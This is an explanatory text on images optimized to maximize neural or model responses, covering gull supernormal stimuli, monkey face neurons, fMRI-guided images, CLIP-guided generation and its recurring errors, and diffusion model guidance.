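When people call an optimized image wrong, they are comparing it with their own concepts. Those concepts depend on neurons, which also respond more strongly to some inputs than others, so researchers can search for the image that excites a neuron most. If that image also looks odd, strange maxima are not unique to artificial networks.

### Supernormal stimuli

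A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated version of a natural signal that provokes a stronger response than the original. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant*, a study of jellyfish lures, describes adult birds that preferred to sit on a gigantic cubical "egg" of the wrong colour. The best-known cases involve gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to make the parent regurgitate food. In 1950, Niko Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported that chicks pecked faster at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes at the end than at a parent's bill.

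Tinbergen had earlier varied the colour of the spot on the gull's bill, and he became famous for showing that chicks prefer red. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) repeated that experiment. According to a news report reposted on the blog *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, black attracted more pecks than red, as it had in Tinbergen's original data. But Tinbergen hadn't shown the colours equally often. When the new team did, chicks tended to peck more at red, as he had believed. Carel ten Cate also found that Tinbergen's account of the result became simpler and more clear-cut each time he published it. These findings concern the natural spot and don't affect the result with the striped rod.

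Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, studied the response to the rod in a related species. Tinbergen and Perdeck had suggested that the response reflects the angle from which a newly hatched chick first sees the bill, but Ross-Smith found little support for this. Chicks did choose food that shared the rod's redness, thinness or stripes, so the response may come from an inborn food preference. The experiments also could not rule out that the response is a by-product of the chick's nervous system.

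The rod beat only the few alternatives that experimenters had built by hand, so the stimulus that would draw the most pecks could be much stranger. The pecking rate also measures only a single reflex in a very young animal. Ross-Smith found that chicks quickly adjusted their pecking with experience, and a high pecking rate doesn't show that a chick mistakes the rod for its parent.

### Letting a neuron steer the search

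Gradient ascent requires a network's weights, and nobody knows the equivalent for a living neuron. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) therefore used an evolutionary search, named XDREAM, over a generator's 4,096-number latent vectors. The search starts with 40 random grey textures. A macaque monkey sees each one for a tenth of a second while an electrode records the neuron's firing rate, which serves as the score. The computer keeps the ten best vectors and adds 30 new ones by recombining and mutating those that scored well. This repeats for up to 250 generations, over one to three hours.

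Ponce and colleagues ran 46 such searches in six monkeys, recording from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing where many neurons respond to complex shapes. The response to the evolved images rose significantly in 45 searches. In 25, responses to the best evolved image and the best photograph differed significantly, and the evolved image produced the stronger response in 24 of those. The exception was a site that responded slightly more to photographs of an animal caretaker wearing a mask and gown.

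Some evolved images resembled faces or bodies, while others showed a black dot on a tan background or a small black square. Few looked lifelike. Ponce and colleagues suggest that a neuron may respond to a direction along which objects differ, and that the evolved images lie further along it than anything an animal would normally see. The 370 cm adult was a similar extrapolation.

The evolved images helped to predict responses to photographs, unlike the GoogLeNet images that caused little of the activity that photographs cause. After several searches in each of three monkeys, Ponce and colleagues used AlexNet's internal activity to find photographs similar to the evolved image. The most similar photographs excited the neurons more than moderately similar or dissimilar ones did, but the evolved images still produced the highest responses.

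In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) instead used an artificial network to predict the firing of neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area in monkeys, and optimized images to increase the predicted firing. When they showed the images to the animals, the targeted sites fired above their naturally occurring levels. A model supplies gradients and can be run for as long as needed, but the search then maximizes the model's prediction, which may be wrong. Ponce and colleagues report that their evolved images could excite neurons even more than images optimized on network models of those neurons.

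### The same neuron with two generators

Part of what people see in an image optimized for a neuron or an artificial unit comes from the generator. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran two searches at once for the same recording site. One used a generator that produces textures and loose fragments, and the other used BigGAN, which produces realistic pictures of objects. The table shows how many searches significantly raised the firing rate at three stages of visual processing, from earliest to latest.

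| Visual area | Texture generator | Object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferior temporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In the last area, the two generators reached similar firing rates with very different pictures. For one site, the texture generator produced a brown curved surface, while BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass. The bird's neck had a similar curved edge. BigGAN rarely makes an image without an object, so it could have supplied the rest of the bird. Someone who saw only the BigGAN picture might conclude that the site detects birds.

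Wang and Ponce tested whether such pairs shared local features by estimating which parts of each image drove the response. These parts overlapped more for two images from the same site than for images from different sites, but the overlap was modest (a median correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.004). In artificial networks, the texture generator consistently produced higher activations, even for units in the final classification layer, but it had no such advantage for neurons in the posterior inferior temporal cortex.

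### Face neurons

Face neurons, in the inferior temporal cortex, fire much more for faces than for other objects. *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* (Bardon, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) used XDREAM to test whether these neurons represent the concept of a face or only visual features that faces tend to have. If a neuron represents the concept, the images that excite it most should look like faces.

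They measured each neuron's selectivity as

(f − n) / (f + n)

where f is its average response to faces and n its average response to other objects, both measured relative to its background firing rate. A face neuron had to score above 0.5, which means that it responded more than three times as strongly to faces. The main analysis used 39 images evolved for face neurons and 47 evolved for neurons that did not prefer faces.

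On average, the evolved images excited the face neurons about as much as photographs of faces did, but some excited them much more. One neuron fired 26 spikes per second above background for human faces, 18 for monkey faces and 64 for its evolved images.

Bardon and colleagues then showed the images to people online in six experiments, without defining "face" or revealing the hypothesis. In the first, participants described each image in one word. For images evolved for face neurons, the most common word was "monkey" (14% of answers), and only 4% of answers were "face". For images evolved for other neurons, 3% of answers were "monkey" and 2% were "face".

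In the second experiment, participants chose one of five categories, so guessing would give 20%. When "face" was an option, they chose it 44% of the time for face-neuron images, 27% for other neurons' images and 97% for photographs of faces. In the third, they saw an evolved image between two photographs and picked the photograph it resembled more. They picked a face over the alternative 68% of the time for face-neuron images and 56% for the others, but they also picked a dog over the alternative 70% and 65% of the time, respectively.

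The last three experiments measured face-likeness more directly. Participants had to click on the mouth, say whether the image contained a face, and rate its "faceness" from 1 to 5. The table gives the entropy of the clicks, which is zero if everyone clicks in the same place and rises as the clicks spread out.

| Images | Entropy of mouth clicks | Answered "yes, a face" | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
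| Photographs of faces | 0.9 | 94% | 4.9 |
| Faces redrawn by the generator | 1.4 | 84% | 3.1 |
| Evolved for face neurons | 2.2 | 19% | 1.6 |
| Evolved for other neurons | 2.5 | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other objects | 2.6 | 5% | 1.2 |

The generator cannot make realistic photographs, so as a control, Bardon and colleagues had it redraw photographs of faces as closely as it could. People still recognized most of the redrawn faces. The generator could therefore have produced a recognizable face, but the search reached high firing rates without one.

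On natural images, the neurons' firing matched people's judgements fairly well. Across photographs of human faces, animals, jack-o'-lanterns and ordinary objects, face neurons' firing had an average correlation of 0.44 with people's ratings, compared with −0.07 for the other neurons. Even among objects without faces, the more selective neurons tended to follow the ratings more closely. But the evolved images, which were optimized to increase firing, produced some of the highest firing rates even though people gave them ratings close to those of chairs and cars.

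Bardon and colleagues point out that people were judging images evolved for monkey neurons. A monkey might see a face where a person doesn't, and "monkey" was the most common description. But people gave photographs of real monkey faces an average rating of at least 3, so the evolved images were not simply good pictures of monkey faces, at least to people.

Another caveat is that a single neuron may respond to features while a population of neurons represents the concept. Suppose a judgement depends on the average response of 100 neurons, each of which responds to a face with a strength of 1. An image that drives one neuron to 2 and leaves the others at 0 has an average of only 0.02, so it would be judged a very poor face despite strongly exciting that neuron. The experiment therefore shows that an image that maximizes a face neuron's response need not look like a face, but it provides little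 evidence about what would maximize a whole brain's judgement.

Ponce and colleagues had scored images by the average response of up to 32 recording sites, a small step towards maximizing the response of a population. In a monkey whose electrodes lay in a face-preferring region, the resulting images shared shapes with photographs of macaques and terriers. Averaging doesn't guarantee a sensible maximum, though, because a search could still find an unnatural pattern that raises many responses at once.

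### Images optimized for human brain regions

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity in the human brain through changes in blood oxygen. Each measurement covers a small block of tissue called a voxel, which contains many neurons. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) used fMRI recordings of people watching film clips to fit a linear model that predicts each voxel's response from the activity of Inception V3, an image classifier. They then started from noise and adjusted images to maximize the predicted responses, using random transformations and Fourier coordinates but no generator.

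The images for voxels in face-selective regions contained eyes and mouths, while those for scene-selective regions suggested buildings, streets and receding ground. Shinkle and Lescroart then made images for five whole regions and showed them to two people in the scanner. In each person, four of the five regions responded most to the images made for them. The difference was significant in three regions for one person but only in the fusiform face area for the other. They also made images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four others. Three regions, including the face area, responded significantly more to the images made for them.

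Because these tests compared optimized images only with one another, they show that the images were selective, but not that they excited the face area more than a real face would. The researchers also judged the images' contents visually, and some of the eyes and mouths may reflect what Inception V3 learned from photographs. Still, the results suggest that an image optimized for a large group of neurons can have more recognizable parts than an image optimized for a single neuron.

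### Metamers and slight biases in human choices

People can also judge inputs that match a network's normal activity instead of maximizing it. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from noise, as Li and colleagues did, and made inputs that match a network's activity for a natural image or sound. They call these inputs model metamers. The network usually gives a metamer the same label as the original, but people and other networks often could not recognize metamers made from the late layers of ordinary networks. Robust training made metamers more recognizable, as it did with Li and colleagues' images.

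A metamer does not push activity above its usual range, so extreme scores cannot fully explain why inputs to artificial networks look strange. The networks also treat as equivalent some inputs that people see as completely different. Human vision has metamers too, such as different mixtures of light that look the same colour, but nobody can calculate them for a person's concept of a face.

Patterns that fool networks can also influence human perception slightly. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of slightly altered photographs and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, although neither showed one. Somewhat more often than chance, people chose the photograph that had been altered to make networks classify it as a cat, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels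 out of 256. They could look for as long as they wanted, so the effect doesn't depend on a brief glimpse.

This suggests that people are weakly sensitive to some non-robust features, although a slight bias in a forced choice is far from mistaking a vase for a cat. The alterations were optimized against networks, so the result doesn't show how strongly alterations optimized against people could affect them.

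### Searching against a person's judgement

In the closest experiments, people evaluate optimized images but don't guide the search. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) optimized pairs of faces so that six network models would disagree about how similar the two faces were, then had 864 people judge random and optimized pairs. With random front-facing synthetic faces, the models predicted people's judgements about equally well. The optimized pairs revealed clear differences between the models and widened the gap between the best ones and human judgements. Because the search targeted disagreement between models, it doesn't show what images a search guided by human judgement would produce.

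A search guided by a person's judgements would be slow. XDREAM can show a neuron about 7,500 different images in a session. At three seconds per judgement, one person would need nearly 42 hours to complete the 50,000 trials used in the simple search for fooling images. Tiredness and changing standards would also add noise. Users of the picture-breeding website guided an evolutionary search to recognizable pictures, but they chose what appealed to them rather than maximizing one fixed concept.

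Nobody appears to have run as strong a search against a whole person's judgement as has been run against networks. The evidence from neurons shows that individual detectors in brains can have odd maxima, but it can't show whether a person's concept of a face does. Testing that would also require a second measure to check the result against. If a search raised a person's own rating of how face-like an image is, the winning image would look like a face to that person by that measure. Any error would appear only if a longer look, a different question or another person gave a different answer.

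## What did steering image generators with CLIP reveal about CLIP's concepts?

The searches described so far mostly maximized one class, unit or neuron at a time. CLIP can score an image against any phrase, so from 2021 programmers and artists could search for the image that CLIP scored highest for "a flaming dog" or "a cat singing a sea shanty". Many of the pictures were recognizable, but they had a few recurring errors. Later experiments changed either the search or CLIP itself, which helps to show where each error came from.

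### How CLIP learns to match pictures and captions

CLIP's image network turns a picture x into a vector v(x), and its text network turns a phrase t into a vector u(t). The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

s(x, t) = v(x)·u(t) / (|v(x)| |u(t)|)

It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes training on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. At each step, the computer takes a batch of N pairs and scores all N² combinations. It then adjusts both networks to raise the scores of the N true pairs and lower those of the N² − N false ones, as *Fine-Grained Classification* (2025) explains in an appendix. For image i, the loss is

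−ln [exp(κs_ii) / Σ_j exp(κs_ij)]

where s_ij is the score of image i with caption j, and κ is a scale factor. The computer adds a similar loss for each caption, comparing it with all the images in the batch.

This loss rewards CLIP for telling the true caption apart from the others in the batch, which may not require a complete description of the scene. Suppose a batch of 1,000 pairs includes a photograph of a big dog chasing a small kitten. Its scaled score κs is 10 for the true caption and 0 for the other 999, which are about soup, cars and weddings. The loss is only 0.04 nats, and CLIP can achieve this by detecting a dog and a kitten. Which animal is big and which is chasing matters only if the batch also contains "a big kitten chasing a small dog". If CLIP gave that caption a scaled score of 10 too, the loss would rise to 0.72. But if such a caption appeared in one batch in 10,000, ignoring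 the difference would raise the average loss by only about 0.00007 nats.

CLIP's developers also tried training a network to write captions, which would have required more attention to word order. CLIP learned to classify images without further training much more efficiently than this network did. Switching from a prediction objective to the contrastive one (telling true image-caption pairs from false ones) made this learning four times as efficient.

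### Steering a generator with a phrase

CLIP doesn't produce images, but its score for how well an image matches a phrase can guide a generator that does. The search is over the generator's latent vector z, as before, with this score in place of the class score. Ryan Murdock's program Big Sleep applied this method to BigGAN. AI Weirdness' *Searching for Bernie* compares CLIP to an art critic that judges how well each picture fits the phrase, while Big Sleep starts from random guesses and improves them. Colton, Smith and colleagues, including Murdock, studied the method's creative potential in *Generative Search Engines* (2021). *Alien Dreams*, ML Berkeley's history of the art scene that grew up around these programs, describes the earliest CLIP-guided results as weird but promising.

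Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, used a different generator, VQGAN, which builds a picture from a grid of learned codes. They reported higher visual quality than several earlier systems, without training either network for the task. Early users of these programs also found that scoring randomly altered copies of the picture made the search more stable.

### Recurring errors

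CLIP often treats a written word as the object it names. Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, called deliberately exploiting this error a typographic attack. In the best-known example, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because it had a handwritten note reading "iPod" on it. According to the technology site The Decoder, CLIP also classified a poodle as a piggy bank when dollar signs were added to the picture. The site says all the tests used one of the smaller versions of CLIP. In another example from the paper, "iPod" was written eight times across a picture of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

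A search can exploit this by writing the word into the picture instead of drawing the object. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, prevented it by adding a second phrase with a negative weight. They maximized

w₁s(x, t₁) + w₂s(x, t₂) + …

where t₁ described the picture they wanted and t₂ was "Optical Character Recognition", with a weight of −0.3 or −0.6.

The habit probably comes from the training data. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) connects it to captions that repeat the words visible in an image. If many photographs showing the word "iPod" have captions containing "iPod", reading the word helps CLIP find the right caption. The association is therefore a real regularity in the data, like the faint pixel patterns that predict a class, except that people can easily see the word. The captions CLIP has to choose from also contribute to the error. It reportedly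 makes fewer such mistakes when one option mentions an apple with a paper label on it.

The pictures also tended to repeat objects or merge them. Fort and Whitaker gave "multiple exposure" a weight of −0.3 to prevent overlapping pictures, and for national flags they also added "cohesive single subject" with a weight of 0.6. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) observed in *FuseDream* that Big Sleep's "flaming dog" mixed the flames and the dog unnaturally. CLIP reduces the whole picture to one vector, so adding a second dog doesn't necessarily lower the score for "dog", and may raise it. Merging is not always a mistake, since some phrases describe merged objects.

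CLIP is poor at tracking which word belongs with which. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, describe an experiment by Yamada and colleagues in which CLIP was given an image of a yellow lemon beside a purple eggplant. As the completion of a sentence about the lemon's colour, CLIP scored "purple" above "yellow", apparently because "purple" accounted for the eggplant. Yamada and colleagues also found that shuffling the words of a sentence hardly changed the score. When Kazemi and colleagues optimized an image for "A big dog chasing a small kitten", they got a big kitten chasing a small dog.

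If two sentences have almost the same text vector, a search for either one has almost the same target, and improving the search cannot recover the difference. A generator might still correctly produce a big dog and a small kitten, but only because its prior reflects how the animals usually look.

Style words have a large effect on how finished a picture looks. Fort and Whitaker added "octane render, unreal engine, ray tracing, volumetric lighting" with a weight of 0.3 to improve the rendering. (Unreal Engine is software for making video games.) They didn't measure the effect of these words separately, but the words probably help because they accompany polished images online. The need for them is hardly an error in CLIP's concept of, say, a dog, because the caption "a dog" doesn't specify a polished picture and fits a crude drawing too.

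### High scores without a visible change

Liu and colleagues showed that CLIP's score can rise without the picture matching the phrase any better. They slightly changed a natural photograph to raise its score for an unrelated text. The new image looked almost identical but scored much higher.

They found the same problem when searching BigGAN's latent vectors. They started from a generated dog and maximized the score for "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture still showed a dog, with slightly different colours. A generator can rule out static, but its pictures can evidently still vary enough to raise CLIP's score without showing a cat.

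Liu and colleagues then replaced the score with AugCLIP, its average over randomly altered copies of the picture:

s_Aug(x, t) = E[s(A(x), t)]

Here A randomly changes the picture's colours, shifts or resizes it, or cuts out part of it. As with the random shifts in feature visualization, a change that works only on one exact image adds little to the average. With AugCLIP, the same search quickly turned the dog into a white cat.

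The ordinary CLIP score rose by a similar amount in both searches. CLIP wrongly gave the dog a high "cat" score, but it gave a cat a similar score, so the search determined which animal appeared. AugCLIP is a different score from CLIP's own, so getting a cat with AugCLIP doesn't show that CLIP's error is gone.

Other failures came from the generator. For "An elephant on top of a roof", BigGAN produced an elephant without a trunk and an unrecognizable roof. Liu and colleagues attribute this to BigGAN's difficulty with unusual combinations of objects, so they generated two pictures and pasted one into the other. This left a visible seam. They removed it by adding a second objective for visual consistency, but both versions had similar AugCLIP scores. So in this example, even the improved score hardly depended on whether the elephant looked like part of the scene.

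### Inverting CLIP from noise

Kazemi and colleagues searched without a generator, so that the contents of their images would have to come from CLIP. They started from a 64 × 64 pixel image of random noise and maximized its similarity to a phrase for 3,400 steps, while altering the image at random and penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels. They enlarged the image twice during the search, to a final size of 224 × 224 pixels.

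The images were often recognizable and combined ideas successfully. The prompt "Panda mad scientist mixing sparkling chemicals" produced a fitting picture, and images made from celebrities' names resembled the people. Some images exaggerated a feature associated with the phrase. The picture for "an interested person" had enlarged ears, which Kazemi and colleagues interpret as a sign of attentive listening. This addition is similar to the arms on the dumbbells.

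To study gender bias, they made 100 images for each phrase and used a different CLIP model to classify each image as a man or a woman. It classified all 100 images for "A nurse in the pediatric ward" as women, compared with one for a firefighter at a fire. It classified 98 of the images for "A successful student in university" as men, but also 96 for a person with a high-paying job and 97 for a person with a low-paying job. For these phrases, the bias seems to be that an unspecified person is a man, not that men are more successful.

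A figure of 98% doesn't measure how strong the bias is, because a small advantage in score can decide every search. Suppose men appear in 55% of the photographs that match a phrase, and images of men score slightly higher on average. Sampling 100 of those photographs would give about 55 men, but 100 searches for the highest score could all give men. The classifier may also have the same bias, although its labels almost always matched the phrase when the phrase specified a gender.

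Kazemi and colleagues also obtained sexual images from harmless phrases. They made 100 images for each of nine celebrities' names and counted how many an automatic safety checker flagged. The table gives the averages for three versions of CLIP with the same design but different training data.

| Training data | Five women | Four men |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private dataset | 66.2 | 14.0 |
| LAION-2B | 17.2 | 10.5 |
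| LAION-400M | 36.8 | 11.0 |

The results vary greatly with the training data, so neither the search nor the checker alone can explain them. For the woman with the highest count, the text vector for her name was already close to those of many sexual words before any search began.

The phrase "A beautiful landscape" also produced flagged images in three separate attempts, but the 20 words closest to its text vector were all innocent, such as "scenic" and "nature". Obscene words appeared only among those closest to the optimized image's vector. The search may have reached a region where an image can match the phrase fairly well but also match unrelated words. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that errors found by inverting CLIP may not appear when people use it to judge ordinary images.

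### Changing the network or the search

Croce and colleagues tested how much CLIP contributes to the noise by running the same simple search with two versions of its image network. One was the original, and the other had undergone a form of robust training. This training keeps a slightly altered photograph's vector close to the one that the original network gave the unaltered photograph, for changes of up to about four of the 256 brightness levels. The search started from a noisy grey image and maximized its similarity to a phrase. It mainly produced noise with the original network, but with the robust one it produced recognizable features of the subject, including famous people and paintings. Since the search was the same, the difference must come from the network.

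Fort and Whitaker did the opposite, leaving CLIP unchanged and improving the search. Their method, Direct Ascent Synthesis, builds an image from many layers at different resolutions, from a single pixel to 224 × 224:

x = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ_r resize(P_r))

P_r is the layer with r × r pixels, "resize" enlarges it to full size, and the tanh function keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. The search adjusts all the layers at once, using random shifts and pixel noise.

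The coarse layers favour large, coherent shapes. Suppose there is no tanh function and each pixel of a 4 × 4 layer controls a block of 56 × 56 pixels in the full image. If all 3,136 pixels in the block should become brighter, their gradients add up and the coarse pixel changes 3,136 times as fast as a single fine one. If half should become brighter and half darker at random, the gradients mostly cancel and the coarse pixel changes only about 56 times as fast. The search therefore produces broad shapes long before much static builds up.

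For prompts such as a volcanic eruption in Iceland, the results looked like natural scenes. Optimizing pixels directly produced the usual noise. Combining random changes with three CLIP models gave only some structure, and adding the layers made the picture coherent. Fort and Whitaker conclude that adversarial patterns may result from a search that ignores the structure of natural images, rather than from a fundamental limitation of networks like CLIP.

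This seems to explain why many earlier images were noisy, but the finest layer can represent any image by itself, so noisy images that score highly still exist. Fort and Whitaker also didn't compare the scores of their natural images with those of noisy ones. They judged the images mostly by eye. They also found that some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason.

The table shows how the two changes affect each error. "Better search" includes both random alterations of the image and the layers at many resolutions.

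| Error | Ordinary CLIP, better search | Robust CLIP, simple search |
|---|---|---|
| Static or no visible change | Mostly disappears | Mostly disappears |
| Written words | Remains | Probably remains |
| Repeated objects | Remains | Unknown |
| Merged objects | Reduced | Unknown |
| Confused word order | Remains | Probably remains |
| Effect of style words | Remains | Probably remains |
| Gender bias and sexual content | Remains | Unknown |

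Most of the entries for the better search follow from experiments already described. Fort and Whitaker still needed negative weights to keep writing and overlapping pictures out of their images. Kazemi and colleagues used a search that suppressed most static and still found confused word order, gender bias and sexual content. Liu and colleagues, however, got clearer pictures of a flaming dog by using AugCLIP and better starting points.

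The entries for robust CLIP are less certain, because Croce and colleagues didn't test for these errors. Their robust network could reconstruct small written details from a photograph's vector, so it evidently still represents text. Changes of four brightness levels also can't erase large letters. Croce and colleagues left the text network unchanged, so sentences that had similar vectors still do. The training also preserves the vectors of ordinary photographs, so it presumably preserves the link between style words and polished images.

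Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, made the text network robust too by training it to keep a sentence's vector nearly the same when one character changes. They could then recover a larger share of the original sentence from its vector. This suggests that a search can recover more of the words from a robust text vector, but not necessarily that the vector captures how the words relate.

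### Image-text models from 2025 and 2026

Many newer models, such as Gemma 3 (2025), combine an image encoder with a language model that answers questions about pictures. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) searched for images that match Gemma 3's internal representation of a word. They took the activity that the word caused in one layer, subtracted the average for 100 other words, and used Direct Ascent Synthesis to find an image that caused similar activity.

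Wybitul and colleagues tried more than 100 concepts. In the first layer, GPT-5 recognized more than half of the images of animals and about 70% of those of seasons when given the category. Without the category, it recognized only the animals reliably. They acknowledge that people would not easily recognize many of the images that GPT-5 recognized.

Many of the images contained words describing the concept instead of a picture of it, even when the search used the first layer. Wybitul and colleagues didn't count these images, but they show that the tendency to substitute words for objects isn't limited to CLIP or its training objective, since Gemma's language model learned to predict text. The tendency may partly come from the image encoder, which was trained separately and stayed fixed while the language model was trained. The targets were single words or short phrases, so the experiment couldn't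 show whether confused word order also persists. Wybitul and colleagues also gave extra weight to the centre of the image to discourage fragmented patterns, which may have hidden any tendency to repeat objects.

The evidence is clearer for images that score highly but look wrong to people. The images of a few coloured dots that fooled OpenCLIP came from a 2026 study, so ordinary models of this kind are still vulnerable.

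The score was unreliable in Gemma's middle layers. Wybitul and colleagues compared the representations of "apple" and "orange" with those of 100 photographs of each fruit and 100 images of white noise. In roughly layers 15 to 22, both words were more similar to the noise than to the photographs. The researchers tried the search for recognizable images in two of these layers, and it failed in both. For Gemma, the score was the researchers' own measure of similarity, and the model had not learned to maximize it for matching words and pictures. In InternVL 3, another model from 2025, the words matched the right photographs in the middle layers too, and the same search produced recognizable animals.

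## What goes wrong when a diffusion model is guided too strongly?

The programs that steered generators with CLIP searched for one high-scoring picture. A diffusion model can instead combine a prior and a score by using the score to adjust every denoising step. In this method, called guidance, the guidance scale sets how strongly the score affects each step. Some guidance makes images look better to people, but too much makes them oversaturated and similar to one another.

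### Adding a label to the denoising steps

At each step, a diffusion model looks at a noisy image x and predicts the noise in it. This prediction also shows in which direction more probable images lie. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the model predicts ε(x), in units of σ, then

∇ ln p(x) ≈ −ε(x) / σ

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and p is the distribution of images with that amount of noise. Researchers call ∇ ln p(x) the score function, although it is unrelated to a concept's score s(x).

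To make an image of class y, the sampler needs the gradient of ln p(x|y) instead. Bayes' rule gives p(x|y) = p(x)p(y|x)/p(y). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and p(y) drops out of the gradient because it doesn't depend on the image:

∇ ln p(x|y) = ∇ ln p(x) + ∇ ln p(y|x)

The diffusion model supplies the first term and a classifier supplies the second. Classifier guidance multiplies the second term by the guidance scale w:

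∇ ln p(x) + w ∇ ln p(y|x)

For images without noise, this is the gradient for the tilted distribution, where the score is the logarithm of the class probability and w replaces β. Setting w = 1 should therefore give ordinary samples from the class.

### Guidance at scale 1 and scale 10

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, applied this method to ImageNet. They trained the classifier on noisy images because it has to classify unfinished images during generation. At each step, the diffusion model outputs a bell curve over slightly cleaner images. They shifted the centre of that curve in the direction that raised the class probability, then drew the next image from the shifted curve.

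Dhariwal and Nichol used a classifier to guide a diffusion model trained without labels. At a guidance scale of 1, the classifier gave the intended classes a probability of around 50%, but the images didn't show those classes. At scale 10, the probability rose to nearly 100%, and the images for "Pembroke Welsh corgi" did look like corgis. Stronger guidance therefore brought the images closer to what people meant by the label, the opposite of what happens when a search has no prior.

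A classifier's errors may explain why scale 1 wasn't enough. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) reports a toy experiment in which guidance at scale 1 with a simple linear classifier often produced points from the wrong class. Larger scales pushed points away from the boundary between classes, where the classifier is uncertain. The same diffusion model could also follow entirely different paths when guided by different classifiers.

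The next table gives Dhariwal and Nichol's results on ImageNet. Precision is the share of generated images that fall in the region occupied by real photographs, and recall is the share of real photographs that fall in the region occupied by generated images. Some of their diffusion models received the label directly in addition to classifier guidance.

| Diffusion model | Scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
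|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without labels | No guidance | 26.2 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without labels | 1 | 33.0 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without labels | 10 | 12.0 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| With labels | No guidance | 10.9 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| With labels | 1 | 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| With labels | 10 | 9.1 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

For the model with labels, raising the guidance scale from 1 to 10 increased precision a little and cut recall by more than a third. FID, which depends on both realism and variety, got worse. By these measures, strong guidance mainly reduced variety, while individual images became slightly more realistic.

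### Guidance without a classifier

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, worried that classifier guidance might improve quality scores by fooling networks, without making better pictures. Each guided step follows a classifier's gradient, as an adversarial attack does, and the usual quality measures also rely on a classifier.

Their alternative uses only the diffusion model. During training, they hid the label from a random share of the examples, so that one network learned to predict the noise both with the label, ε(x, y), and without it, ε(x). Sampling then uses

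ε(x) + w [ε(x, y) − ε(x)]

At w = 1, this is just the prediction with the label. Above 1, it exaggerates the difference that the label makes. (Ho and Salimans use a weight that is lower by one, so their 3 is w = 4 here.)

The experiments tested a range of guidance weights on ImageNet. The Inception score in the table rises when a standard classifier labels individual images confidently and the full set of images covers many classes. It doesn't reward variety within a class.

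| w | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.4 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 298 |
| 4 | 19.8 | 407 |
| 5 | 21.5 | 421 |

The images, as a set, matched real photographs best when classifier-free guidance was very weak. As guidance got stronger, they became steadily easier to classify and less like the real distribution. Classifier guidance involves a similar trade-off, and since classifier-free guidance uses no classifier, attacking one isn't necessary to produce it. Classifier guidance may still fool networks to some extent.

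Classifier-free guidance usually gives better images too. *Generative Models* (2026) attributes this to what each network has to learn. A classifier can ignore most of an image as long as it predicts the label, whereas a model of p(x|y) has to account for the image's full structure. The argument is strongest at w = 1. At higher weights, the extra push comes from the difference between two predictions, and anything the label doesn't affect cancels out. As in the fooling images, this push exaggerates whatever distinguishes the class from everything else.

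### Saturated colours and lost variety

Ho and Salimans noticed saturated colours in their images at w = 4, which the formula may explain. Suppose the label slightly raises the model's prediction for a pixel's red value, from 0.5 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. At w = 4, the guided prediction is 0.5 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.9. At w = 10, it is 1.5, which is above the maximum, so the computer cuts it back to 1, the strongest red possible.

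Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, measured how far pixel values fell outside the valid range when they guided an ImageNet model with a classifier. The highest guidance scale they tried that kept pixel values in range was 5, and its images also looked best to them. Higher scales introduced visual oddities, and lower ones didn't reliably produce the class. They judged the images by eye and tested only a few classes.

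Strong guidance reduces variety because it pushes samples towards whatever is most distinctive about a class, so samples that start from different noise end up in the same small region. Composition may become simpler for a similar reason. If many web photographs are cluttered, a picture of one isolated subject may match its label more clearly. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) gives this as a case where sharpening the distribution would help, since users may prefer such pictures to typical ones.

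### Why guidance overshoots

Guidance only approximates the tilted distribution, even if the diffusion model and the classifier are both perfect, so these effects may not be what that distribution requires at high w. The sampler that Zhou and colleagues used on DINOv3 is also approximate. At each noise level, guidance tilts the distribution of noisy images. To end up with the right samples, it would have to tilt the distribution of clean images first and then add noise, which gives a different result.

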